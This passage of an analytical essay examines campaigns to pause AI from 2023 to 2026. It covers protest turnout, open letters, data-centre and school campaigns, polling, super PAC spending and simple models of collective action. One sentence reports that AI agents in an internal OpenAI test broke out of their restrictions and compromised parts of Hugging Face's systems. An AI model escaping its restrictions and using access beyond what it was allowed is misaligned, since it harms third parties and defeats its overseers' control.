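Some results of the moratorium outlasted it. The new rules, which took full effect in 2004, required labels on food made from GM ingredients, exempting only accidental or technically unavoidable traces of up to 0.9% of each ingredient. The labels let shoppers keep punishing any supermarket chain that went back to selling GM food. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but the ruling did not make supermarkets stock GM food. When the EU allowed member countries to opt out of growing GM crops in 2015,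 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory.

The campaigners had much less success where shoppers could not tell whether GM crops had been used. European farmers kept feeding their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, because meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. Mad cow disease had already damaged trust in food regulators, and the first GM crops offered farmers lower costs but gave shoppers little reason to want them. A clearly labelled GM tomato purée, introduced in British supermarkets in 1996, sold well at first, so shoppers' resistance developed later.

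When contracts, labels and a legal default protect a campaign's gains, the campaign depends much less on premise 5. It can lose nine-tenths of its marchers and keep its result, but it needs some people to stay and follow the approval committees, test products and publicise broken promises. A few paid specialists can do much of that work, but a supermarket will fear them only while it believes that enough of its customers would still shop elsewhere.

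## The campaigns to pause AI, 2023 to 2026

In Britain and the United States, a company needs no permission to train a more powerful AI model. The legal default helped European opponents of GM crops, but here it works against campaigners for a pause, who have to get governments or the companies to make a new decision. Since 2023 they have tried to do this through open letters and, increasingly, marches.

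### Signatures

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first widely noticed letter in March 2023, asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 had about twice as many signatories by July 2026. The two texts contain different demands and many people may have signed both, so these totals don't show that the number of supporters doubled.

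Nearly nine in ten of the 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so within about a day of its publication, by which time Zvi had counted 1,224 names (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The organisers had probably collected most of the names privately, which spares people from being the first to sign in public. Zvi also credits the letter's wording, which asks only for the means to slow development later, so an employee could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come.

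### Turnout

Marching takes more effort than signing, so turnout is a better measure of commitment. The table gives the range of counts for the main protests.

| Date | Protest | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, first PauseAI UK protest | 2 |
| May 2024 | London | About 20 |
| June 2025 | London, outside Google DeepMind | A few dozen to about 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | London, joint march | 300 at its peak, 500 over the day |
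| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 to about 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout in about 50 American cities and campuses | No national total |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, organised most of the London protests through its British branch. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026) that only he and the organiser attended the first one. The attendance count for May 2024 comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts attendance in June 2025 at "a few dozen", while a reader commenting on Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) suggested that about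 75 of the more than 100 people who had signed up came.

The crowds became harder to count as they grew. Miller and Transformer both put the February 2026 march at around 300. The figure of 500 is an estimate by Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI UK, of everyone who came that day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller explains that people arrive and leave at different times, that he reports the largest number present at once, and that in February he could never see everybody from one spot.

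The organiser of the San Francisco marches counted nearly 200 people in March. Financial Express reported about 400 in July, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, put the number only at more than 200. Attendance may therefore have doubled in four months or hardly changed.

The 20 October walkout covered far more places. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and campuses, and UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24, reports more than 50 cities. Neither gives a national turnout figure. KQED saw about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Fifty rallies of that size would total about 1,200 people, while an average of 200 per rally would bring the total to about 10,000. The number of places is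 better evidence of how many local organisers the campaign had found than of how many people would join them.

News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people marched on 21 November. A correspondent for the Russian agency TASS, cited in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, estimated about 1,000, and ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) gives roughly the same figure. Pull the Plug held its own march two weeks later. More than 30 organisations backed it, but News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) and LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) both put attendance in the hundreds. If fewer than 1,000 people came, the organisations brought an average of at most 33 each, so support from many organisations doesn't guarantee a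 large crowd.

### Growth from inside or outside

Miller wrote in early 2026 that attendance at his protests had doubled about every seven months. Attendance grew from about 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, which is nearly four doublings in 27 months and consistent with his estimate. A reader objected that half of the February crowd had come with Pull the Plug. Counting only the other 150 people gives a doubling every nine months, and attendance had dipped between those dates. Miller conceded that his estimate was rough, but thought 150 was too low because many people had come for both groups.

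At his rate, 300 people in February would have become about 710 by 21 November. That is consistent with "hundreds" and not far below 1,000, so the trend may have continued. But a campaign can grow at this rate whether newcomers join because participants recruit them or because of the news.

Suppose that 1,000 people marched in November, including 40% of February's 300 marchers, a return rate near the top of the range for Hong Kong students from one year to the next. Then 120 people were returning and 880 were new. To replace the 180 who dropped out, February's marchers needed to bring in 180 of the newcomers, or about one in five. If only 500 people marched, 380 were new, and February's marchers needed to bring in nearly half of them.

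Much of the recruitment came from outside the campaigns. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents broke out of their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his post had more than 170 million views. Others had resigned over similar fears but drew far less attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, add that company heads then kept the subject in the news by calling for a slowdown.

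Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the rate before the summer. Far more people registered as supporters. Foot writes that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days. If at least 20,000 people signed up, at most one in twenty of them joined the 1,000-person march in London two months later, in November. Many of the others presumably lived too far away, but a news shock seems to attract many more registered supporters than marchers.

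Miller expects his campaign to grow mainly as AI improves and worries more people, rather than by its own momentum. He thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and that PauseAI's job is to give them something to do once they are worried. This resembles Granovetter's model, except that people are waiting for evidence about AI rather than for other people to join, so one more marcher doesn't make anyone else more likely to march. If Miller is right, protests could grow very large without passing a tipping point, and they could shrink again if AI progress slowed or came to seem less frightening.

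Miller's plans also depend on a shock. In one scenario, a million people march on Westminster after an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction. His reader calculated that steady doubling would produce a march of only about 10,000 by early 2029, so the catastrophe would have to make it 100 times larger. The reader estimated a 0.5% chance that the trend would continue, such a warning would come and the government would respond. Miller replied that a serious warning was more likely than the reader thought, and that the government would then probably respond. The events of September 2026, though not a catastrophe, gave the campaign enormous publicity, but the next London march was at most a few times larger than February's.

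Attendance has also depended on a few people's work. Miller says that turnout always rises and falls with the effort put into organising, and that it was low in February 2025 because he was busy. When he wrote, about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people would reliably come to an event. The branch cost about £100,000 a year, all of it paid by PauseAI's global organisation, which could pay only until mid-2026. Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members in October, has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Both groups therefore had someone to pay the start-up cost, as premise 3 requires, but neither had shown that it could do without its backers.

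A critical mass of this size can get politicians' attention without a crowd. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute test one of its models before release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test a later model before release, though the timing may have been a coincidence. Miller's group also helped to arrange a parliamentary debate, and he believes three MPs used its notes there. One of them later proposed an amendment the group had drafted. A film screening in Parliament attracted only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff.

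### What a freeze would stop

The early protesters were worried about future AI and had often been at odds with critics of its present harms. The February march brought the two groups together. Pull the Plug's founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to a PauseAI press release (2026), PauseAI UK wanted a global pause in frontier research, Pull the Plug wanted to stop harms from current products, and a third group, Assemble, wanted randomly chosen citizens to have a say. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who feared for their livelihoods and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Several people had not followed that week's big AI news story, which suggests the invitation had reached people outside the field.

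Larger organisations joined during 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the backing of PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and several Christian and family organisations. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders launched Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the October walkout. The 18 partners listed on Irreplaceable's web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, include National Nurses United, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. The page presents the nuclear freeze as its model.

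Unlike the nuclear freeze, "Freeze AI" has no single agreed meaning. Protesters in San Francisco wanted AI development to stop until Congress and the public could set limits, but some of their signs were about water and data centres. In Colorado, an organiser quoted in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* demanded a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech" at the Boston walkout.

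The power to grant each of these demands lies with a different authority. Colorado can refuse data centres and a school board can remove software, but neither can make the world's laboratories stop training new models. Suppose 1,000 people join a walkout, 500 mainly because of data centres, 300 because of jobs and schools, and 200 because of superintelligence. If their state then bans new data centres, half the crowd may feel it has won, although no laboratory has slowed its work.

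The two London marches of late 2026 had different concerns and demands. In November, the marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about human extinction and wanted an immediate international moratorium. In December, marchers talked to ETV Bharat about jobs, farmland and corporate power, and called for a halt to "dirty data centres" on their banners. Nobody has published how many people went to both marches, so adding the two crowds could count some people twice.

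A vague demand can also put people off. Sloan wrote that he would not have joined the July march in San Francisco if it had been against AI in general. Miller uses worries about jobs or autonomous weapons as a first step towards discussing extinction, but he thinks a broad movement will be tempted to weaken its demands. He is glad that the word "pause" is in his group's name.

The groups disagree about tactics as well. Pull the Plug favours direct action, such as interrupting an industry dinner. A video of one member's outburst at a conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls such methods "extremely counterproductive" because they let companies portray the whole movement as criminal. Like Heckathorn's purists and pragmatists, both sides would gain from a joint campaign but would run it differently.

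### Data centres

People who live beside a proposed data centre have a much larger private stake than supporters of a global pause. The Irish Times' *‘People are frightened’* (2026) describes Auchtertool, a Scottish village of 600 people where a developer wants to build a data centre. It would cover more land than the village and use twice as much power as Edinburgh. One opponent rents out a log cabin opposite the site. If he expected to lose £40,000 in property value and income, a £500 donation to a legal fund would need to raise the chance of stopping the project by 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile.

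Villagers also know one another, and when a data centre is planned for a field next door, they know who else has a reason to object. In LBC's *Ministers must ‘get a grip’ on data centre applications, campaigners say*, a campaigner from East Ayrshire says that her group had about 800 members within weeks. The charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland published an online map of the proposed sites and planned to add details of local groups. The map plays the role of the well-connected organiser in the models, since it lets people in one village find allies in the next. The charity's list of supporters has grown from 400 to 4,000.

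On 14 November 2026 these groups marched to the Scottish Parliament. KP.RU's *В Шотландии тысячи человек вышли на улицы против строительства дата-центров для ИИ* gives the organisers' estimate of about 6,000 people and says more than 80 organisations supported the march. Yeni Şafak's *Thousands march in Edinburgh against large-scale AI data centers* says only "thousands". Even if the organisers overestimated, the crowd was probably several times larger than the one in London a week later, though Scotland has less than a tenth of the United Kingdom's population.

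The campaign also got results quickly. In April, the head of Britain's electricity system operator was still offering to help developers who wanted to build in Scotland. By October, according to Daily Business' *Data Centre opponents gather to demand action* (2026), the Scottish government had told councils to inform ministers of large projects and had paused approvals until it issued new planning guidance. Lebanon24's *تمرّد على عمالقة التكنولوجيا*, summarising a column in the Guardian, says the pause could last up to a year. Both the pause and the largest march came after months of objections from local groups, so the march can't have caused the pause. One member of the Scottish Parliament said that in 25 years in politics he had never seen so many objections to a planning matter.

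Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted on 2 June 2026 to ban data centres, with more than 86% in favour. Коммерсантъ's *Шотландцы выступили против строительства дата-центров в стране* describes the city as the first in the United States to do so by popular vote, and says that several others had already imposed moratoria. A developer needs permission to build, so in these disputes the legal default favours the opponents, as it did with GM crops.

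Stopped projects are an imperfect measure of the campaigners' success. The Guardian's columnist compares the rush to build data centres to past railway and canal manias and expects developers to abandon many of the proposals anyway. Some decisions may also be reversed, because a government that has only paused approvals can resume them, and Scottish business leaders warn that delay will cost the country investment.

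### Schools

Parents and teachers are also well placed to organise. They meet at the same schools, teachers often have a union, and a local authority can give them much of what they want without a national law. Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts had announced restrictions on generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle school students, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

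School rules can also solve an assurance problem. At the Colorado School of Mines, the student who organised the October walkout complained that many of her classmates use AI freely for homework and tests, which others find unfair. A student who does her own work may get a lower grade than one who uses AI, so she might be willing to give it up only if everyone else did. A rule for the whole class removes that risk. AI companies that would pause if their rivals did are in a similar position, but it is harder to check whether laboratories are complying than to supervise thirty students during a test.

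Restrictions in schools do little to slow AI development. A parent who wants her ten-year-old to learn to write without a chatbot can get that from a school board, and may have no opinion about superintelligence.

### Do local campaigns feed the general one?

Local campaigns could give the general campaign experienced organisers and a steady supply of recruits. Data-centre opponents from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff travelled to London for the December march. The environmental organisation Food & Water Watch was a partner in the American walkout. Fournes welcomes data centres as a "very physical, concrete object of protest", unlike superintelligence. In Savage Minds' *Scotland's Data Centre Boom*, members of the Edinburgh coalition connect data centres to wider complaints, such as military uses of AI and the power of technology companies.

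But that coalition asked the Scottish government for a pause in building data centres, proper studies of their impact and public consultation. None of this requires anyone to stop developing more powerful models. If a data centre's developer moves to another country, a villager can get everything they wanted while PauseAI's members gain nothing.

Whether local victories add up to a slowdown depends on how many sites developers have to choose from. Suppose a company needs ten data centres and has found 25 possible sites. Each village that blocks one gets everything it wanted, but the first 15 refusals cause the company only some delay and expense. The sixteenth reduces its total computing power, because it then has too few sites. The production function is therefore steep for each village but starts flat for the general campaign. A coordinated refusal across many places could get past the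 flat part, but no village has a private reason to keep going after its own site is safe.

Local disputes may work like campaign A's adverts, bringing newcomers to marches as long as developers keep proposing sites. Participation would outlast the disputes only if enough people stayed after a decision on their own site. It is too early to tell whether they will, because Scottish planners had yet to decide on 24 projects in early September. The December march is mildly discouraging because it drew only hundreds of people, despite support from data-centre groups and more than 30 partner organisations. But few people would travel from Fife to London for an afternoon, and residents who marched for the first time in Edinburgh may be easier to recruit for the next cause.

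The two kinds of campaign also compete for people's time. Somebody who spends every evening reading planning documents has no time to lobby her MP about a treaty, though the general campaign loses nothing if she would never have lobbied anyway. In October, when Miller handed out leaflets outside a London Underground station, people of all ages stopped to talk, mostly about children's thinking skills and careless work in the office. Younger people were more likely to mention the end of humanity.

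### Support and priority

Polls suggest premise 1 is easily met. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

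The firm published these results a day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of him. The rush of volunteers that week may therefore have been mostly people who already favoured a pause and now felt it was urgent. Support might also be lower in a real legislative fight, where opponents would stress the cost of a pause and the risk of falling behind China.

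Polls that ask whether people support a bill count voters who would change their vote over AI the same as those who soon forget the bill, though politicians have more reason to fear the first group. To measure the size of that group, pollsters would have to ask people to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration, or ask whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over the issue. Protest turnout offers an indirect clue. San Francisco has about 800,000 residents and several of the leading laboratories, yet only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office on the day of the walkout, a Tuesday.

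Similar levels of support can produce very different amounts of action. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area, only slightly more than the 68% who favoured the Sanders and Casar bill six months later. Voters in Monterey Park banned data centres in a single ballot. Supporters of the bill had to wait for the House of Representatives, which had just begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI said any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year.

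## Where the models fail for diffuse causes that rest on expertise

Regulating advanced AI is a diffuse cause, because the benefits of regulation spread so widely that few people gain much individually. It is also an expert-heavy cause, meaning that most people must rely on specialists to judge the problem and the remedy. Voters in Monterey Park could judge for themselves what a data centre would do to their neighbourhood, but hardly anyone can judge alone whether the next AI model would be dangerous. Oliver and colleagues built their model around a threatened school, and several of the model's assumptions fail for a cause like AI regulation.

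### Interest that depends on trust

The 1985 model treats the value of the school to each homeowner as a fixed number that she knows and can compare with the cost of giving. Someone deciding whether to support a pause on AI has to rely on experts who disagree, so how much she values a pause depends on which of them she believes.

Suppose that a pause would save her from a $50,000 loss if the scientists who warn of disaster are right, and would cost her $500 in delayed products and lower pension returns if they are wrong. If q is the chance that they are right, her interest is

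V = 50,000q − 500(1 − q)

She gains from a pause if q is above about 1%. A pause is worth $510 to her if q is 2%, but would leave her about $250 worse off if q is 0.5%. She cannot tell which figure is correct, so one persuasive interview could turn her from a supporter into an opponent.

Trust can also shift for many people at once. Under the formula for group size, a large group almost certainly contains somebody willing to start a campaign, provided that people's willingness varies independently. If a million supporters all rely on the same five scientists, a scandal involving those scientists would weaken everybody's interest at the same time.

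A crowd is also poor evidence on a technical question. Villagers who protest about the smell from a factory have each smelled it, but 10,000 people might march about AI because they all read the same book. Their march would show a newcomer that many people are worried, but it would be weak evidence that the book is right.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether a policy works. Nobody can see the risk of extinction rise or fall, so supporters of AI regulation can't easily check whether their experts or policies deserve confidence.

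Campaigners often respond by explaining the science again. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) interviewed an American environmental leader who admitted having assumed that "if you just realized the truths I know, you would agree". Evidence that laypeople can assess may work better. For example, an expert who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is easier to believe than one who profits from the warning. Campaigners can also choose a demand that people can support without settling the technical dispute, as the nuclear freeze campaign did.

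People have wanted regulation despite being uncertain about the experts. But an interest based on trust in others is probably easier to lose than a homeowner's interest in the price of her house, and it may not be strong enough to make people give up their weekends to campaign.

### Experts and marchers

The 1985 model adds contributions together in units of a single resource, such as dollars or hours. But a specialist's testimony and a marcher's presence have no common unit. A cause that relies on expertise needs specialists to tell a committee how to test an AI model and marchers to show legislators that voters care, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

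The simplest repair is to give the production function two inputs. Let e be the chance that officials accept the experts' case, and m the chance that they act on it if they do. The chance of regulation is then

P = em

A campaign with respected scientists and almost no public following might have e = 0.8 and m = 0.1, which gives it an 8% chance. Adding enough scientists to raise e to 0.9 would increase that chance by one percentage point, while adding enough supporters to raise m to 0.2 would increase it by eight. A campaign with large crowds and no credible experts would gain more from adding experts. Experts and marchers are therefore strategic complements, meaning that having more of one increases the effect of adding the other.

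Credibility is also an unusual resource because a campaign keeps it when it sends experts to testify, but can lose it through a single exaggerated claim. That claim may also hurt other organisations. Leicht thinks the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had funded some AI safety work, badly hurt the whole field.

Increasing one input can therefore reduce the other. Suppose a rowdy march raises m from 0.1 to 0.3 but lowers e because officials associate the scientists with the marchers. The march still helps if e stays above about 0.27. If e drops to 0.2, the chance of regulation falls from 8% to 6%, even though the campaign looks stronger.

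Some coalitions avoid this problem of contributions that differ in kind by specifying what they need from each member. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), an alliance of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, campaigned for the American health reform of 2010. According to Skocpol, each organisation on its steering committee had to assign two staff members and contribute resources worth at least $500,000, including $100,000 in cash, though smaller groups led by minorities could pay less. A rich member therefore could not contribute only money.

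### When the best-informed people work for the industry

In the simulations by Oliver and colleagues, contributions were highest when the people who cared most also had the most resources. For AI regulation, one of the scarcest resources is knowledge of what the leading companies are doing, and many people who have it depend on those companies for their income.

Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of her employer's shares and expects a pause to reduce their value by a fifth. She would gain from the pause only if she valued it at more than $600,000. She may also lose her job if she speaks out. The model can't simply add her knowledge to the campaign's resources, because her employer may be able to stop her from sharing it.

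Employees can still influence a company from inside. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light federal regulation. He had given the group the same amount earlier in 2026, but many OpenAI employees objected after the group helped defeat a candidate who favoured stricter rules. Their objections kept more money from the group than most protest groups could raise.

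Companies also fund campaigns to regulate them. Public First, a rival political network, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the network's Public First Action group. Anthropic's support may reflect its leaders' beliefs, a commercial interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to meet, or both. Either way, a campaign that depends on this money would struggle to demand a law that Anthropic opposed.

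Environmental groups had a similar problem in the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance with large companies that drafted a climate bill. Skocpol argues that the companies could bargain for favourable terms inside the alliance while belonging to business associations that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had to stand by every concession to keep the alliance from collapsing, so they kept making more.

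Legal protection for whistleblowers would make speaking out less risky, and donors without shares in AI companies could pay for independent experts. Neither fully replaces people who can see unreleased models. This assumption therefore matters more for a campaign's evidence than for its turnout, since few marchers need access to a laboratory.

### Opponents who respond

The 1985 model leaves out opponents, such as the companies that a law would restrict, although they can spend more as the campaign grows.

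To see what this changes, let x be the campaign's spending and y its opponents' spending. Suppose that the chance of regulation equals the campaign's share of the total:

P = x/(x + y)

If regulation would cost the companies W, they should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces their expected loss by more than a dollar. As long as x is below W, their best choice is

y = √(Wx) − x

which leaves the campaign with a chance of

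P = √(x/W)

Suppose the companies would lose $1 billion from regulation. If the campaign spends $10 million, the companies spend $90 million, and the chance of regulation is 10%. If the campaign raises its spending to $40 million, the companies raise theirs to $160 million, and the chance is 20%. It would have been 31% if the companies had stayed at $90 million.

The campaign has to spend $250 million, a quarter of what the companies stand to lose, to have an even chance of winning. The companies start to cut their spending only beyond that point, because another dollar no longer protects enough profit to be worth spending. When the campaign has spent $10 million, another dollar raises its chance of winning by one in 200 million, so a donor who thought only of her own gain would give that dollar only if she had at least $200 million at stake.

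Returns decelerate under this formula even if the opponents never respond, so it doesn't prove that opposition always removes the accelerating stretch that premise 2 requires. It does show how a campaign can grow fourfold and gain much less than its members expected. The calculation also treats a dollar as equally useful to both sides, although opponents often have the easier task. An American bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps.

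### Election spending in 2026

Organised opponents of AI regulation were active in the American elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of the candidates. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from Brockman and investors in OpenAI. Public First followed a few months later to counter it.

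The first two rows of the table come from CNBC's count up to 20 October, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The other rows come from NDTV Profit's report after the election.

| | Leading the Future: lighter rules | Mainly Public First: stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Congressional general election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
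| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The final totals are higher partly because they cover the last weeks of the campaign, and Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

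Supporters of stricter rules outspent their main opponents, which the formula would not predict for a diffuse cause. But both networks promote AI and get much of their money from people in the technology industry. Public First wants more oversight, so its spending does not measure support for a pause. The totals also leave out lobbying and other donations. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta alone had planned to put $65 million into two committees for state elections.

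Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary by 35% to 39% although his side spent nearly twice as much on the race. We can't tell from one close race what either side's money achieved. Leading the Future had a better record elsewhere, but many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

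Much of this spending did not try to persuade voters about AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to advertise on whatever issues mattered to voters, even if the advertisements never mentioned AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one online advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The network seems to have been buying goodwill from future legislators.

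It may not have bought their votes. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails after his election. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Still, access to a legislator can be enough to delay or weaken a bill.

The industry's spending did not simply rise as its opponents grew stronger. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance researchers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Bores race had also mobilised supporters of regulation and cost Leading the Future Brockman's second donation.

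A better model would therefore make an opponent's spending somewhat less effective when voters notice who is paying. A campaign can draw attention to this by publicising the donors, which costs far less than matching their donations but works less well against private lobbying.

### One campaign, several goods

Everyone in the school example wants the same thing, unlike the crowds at the 2026 AI marches. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence.

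A coalition's membership can overstate its support for any one bill when members want different regulations. Suppose that 400 of its 1,000 members would work only for limits on new models, 400 only for limits on data centres, and 200 for either. A bill for either limit would have 600 active supporters. If the production function is P(r) = r², where r is the number of active supporters as a share of the 1,000 needed to make success certain, the bill has a 36% chance of passing. With a linear function it would have a 60% chance, so division does more harm when the function is accelerating.

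The best demand may also change over time. Leicht argues that a movement would now have an unworkable demand if it had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing used to train a model. Specialists can switch to a better policy within weeks, but he thinks members of a mass movement often see such changes as betrayal. He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand but could not transfer their support to another.

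HCAN's history suggests that coalitions can be more flexible than this. Its members agreed on detailed principles before the legislative fight began, including a government-run insurance plan that people could choose over private ones. When the Senate would not accept that plan, HCAN dropped the demand and kept lobbying for the rest of the bill. But its members still stood to get most of what they wanted. A data-centre group asked to support a treaty on superintelligence instead might have no such reason to stay.

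### Several governments

The school board could keep the school open without asking anyone else. A single country can require audits or protect whistleblowers, but it can't pause AI development everywhere. If it stops its own companies, companies abroad may take the lead. Someone who favours a joint pause may therefore oppose one that binds only her own country, so her interest in a national law can be negative.

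The need for other governments to agree also flattens the production function. Suppose American campaigners raise the chance that their government agrees to a treaty from 20% to 40%, and China would agree half the time if the United States did. The campaign then raises the chance of a treaty by only ten percentage points. If a third government must also agree and would do so half the time, the gain is five points. American campaigners have little influence over the other two governments, and citizens of an authoritarian state may be unable to campaign at all.

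A government could pass a law that takes effect only when named rivals adopt equivalent rules. Like a conditional pledge, this would remove the fear of acting alone, although each government would still need to verify what the others did. Only a few countries have companies near the frontier, so the number of governments required may be manageable. At the London march in February 2026, PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, cited nuclear weapons as a reason for global cooperation and argued that nations can choose coordination over competition, Transformer reported.

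The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments can jointly restrict an industry. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick recounts in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* that American producers were slow to support the treaty, but endorsed it once they realised they could profit from the restrictions. Congress eventually taxed those profits away. AI companies would be harder to persuade to support a pause, because it would stop them from developing their most valuable new products. Limits that protected existing companies from new competitors might appeal to them more.

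This assumption matters most for campaigns that want a global pause. California and Colorado have passed their own AI laws, whose main authors won seats in the House of Representatives in November 2026.

### Insiders against mass politics

Leicht also opposes a mass movement because he thinks fear for jobs, dislike of technology companies and concern for the environment attract people more easily than arguments about losing control of AI. A movement that needs people with those concerns will come to reflect their priorities, and politicians can satisfy it with laws that do little for safety.

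Leicht also fears that organisers would damage support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht argues that public opposition to the ban persuaded them because it was genuine, and that they might have ignored this opposition if the ban's supporters could have traced it to AI safety groups and their donors. On this view, politicians treat a few thousand callers as a sample of many silent voters. A senator who thinks each of 5,000 callers stands for 100 other people would take the calls to represent half a million people, but only 25,000 if she learned that an organiser had prompted them and decided that each stood for only five.

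His third concern is the reputation of experts. He cites research suggesting that radical activists can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that the public would see them that way in AI, because the same donors are likely to fund both. Instead of a mass movement, he recommends separate groups that each speak for a narrow constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright. He gives Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, as an example to follow.

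Politicians may not discount organised pressure as heavily as Leicht expects. Melnick quotes a congressional aide who said that environmental groups could "dump 5,000 or 10,000 signatures on you in pretty short order". The aide knew the groups had collected those signatures but still took them seriously.

Another reply is that the public will become involved whatever the experts prefer. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that safety advocates should help guide popular anger without lecturing people. It warns that factual corrections can make people who live near data centres feel that experts think they are stupid. Waging Nonviolence (2025) adds that disasters and scandals tend to amplify existing movements more than they create new ones. If so, a campaign that starts organising only after a crisis will be too late to make full use of it.

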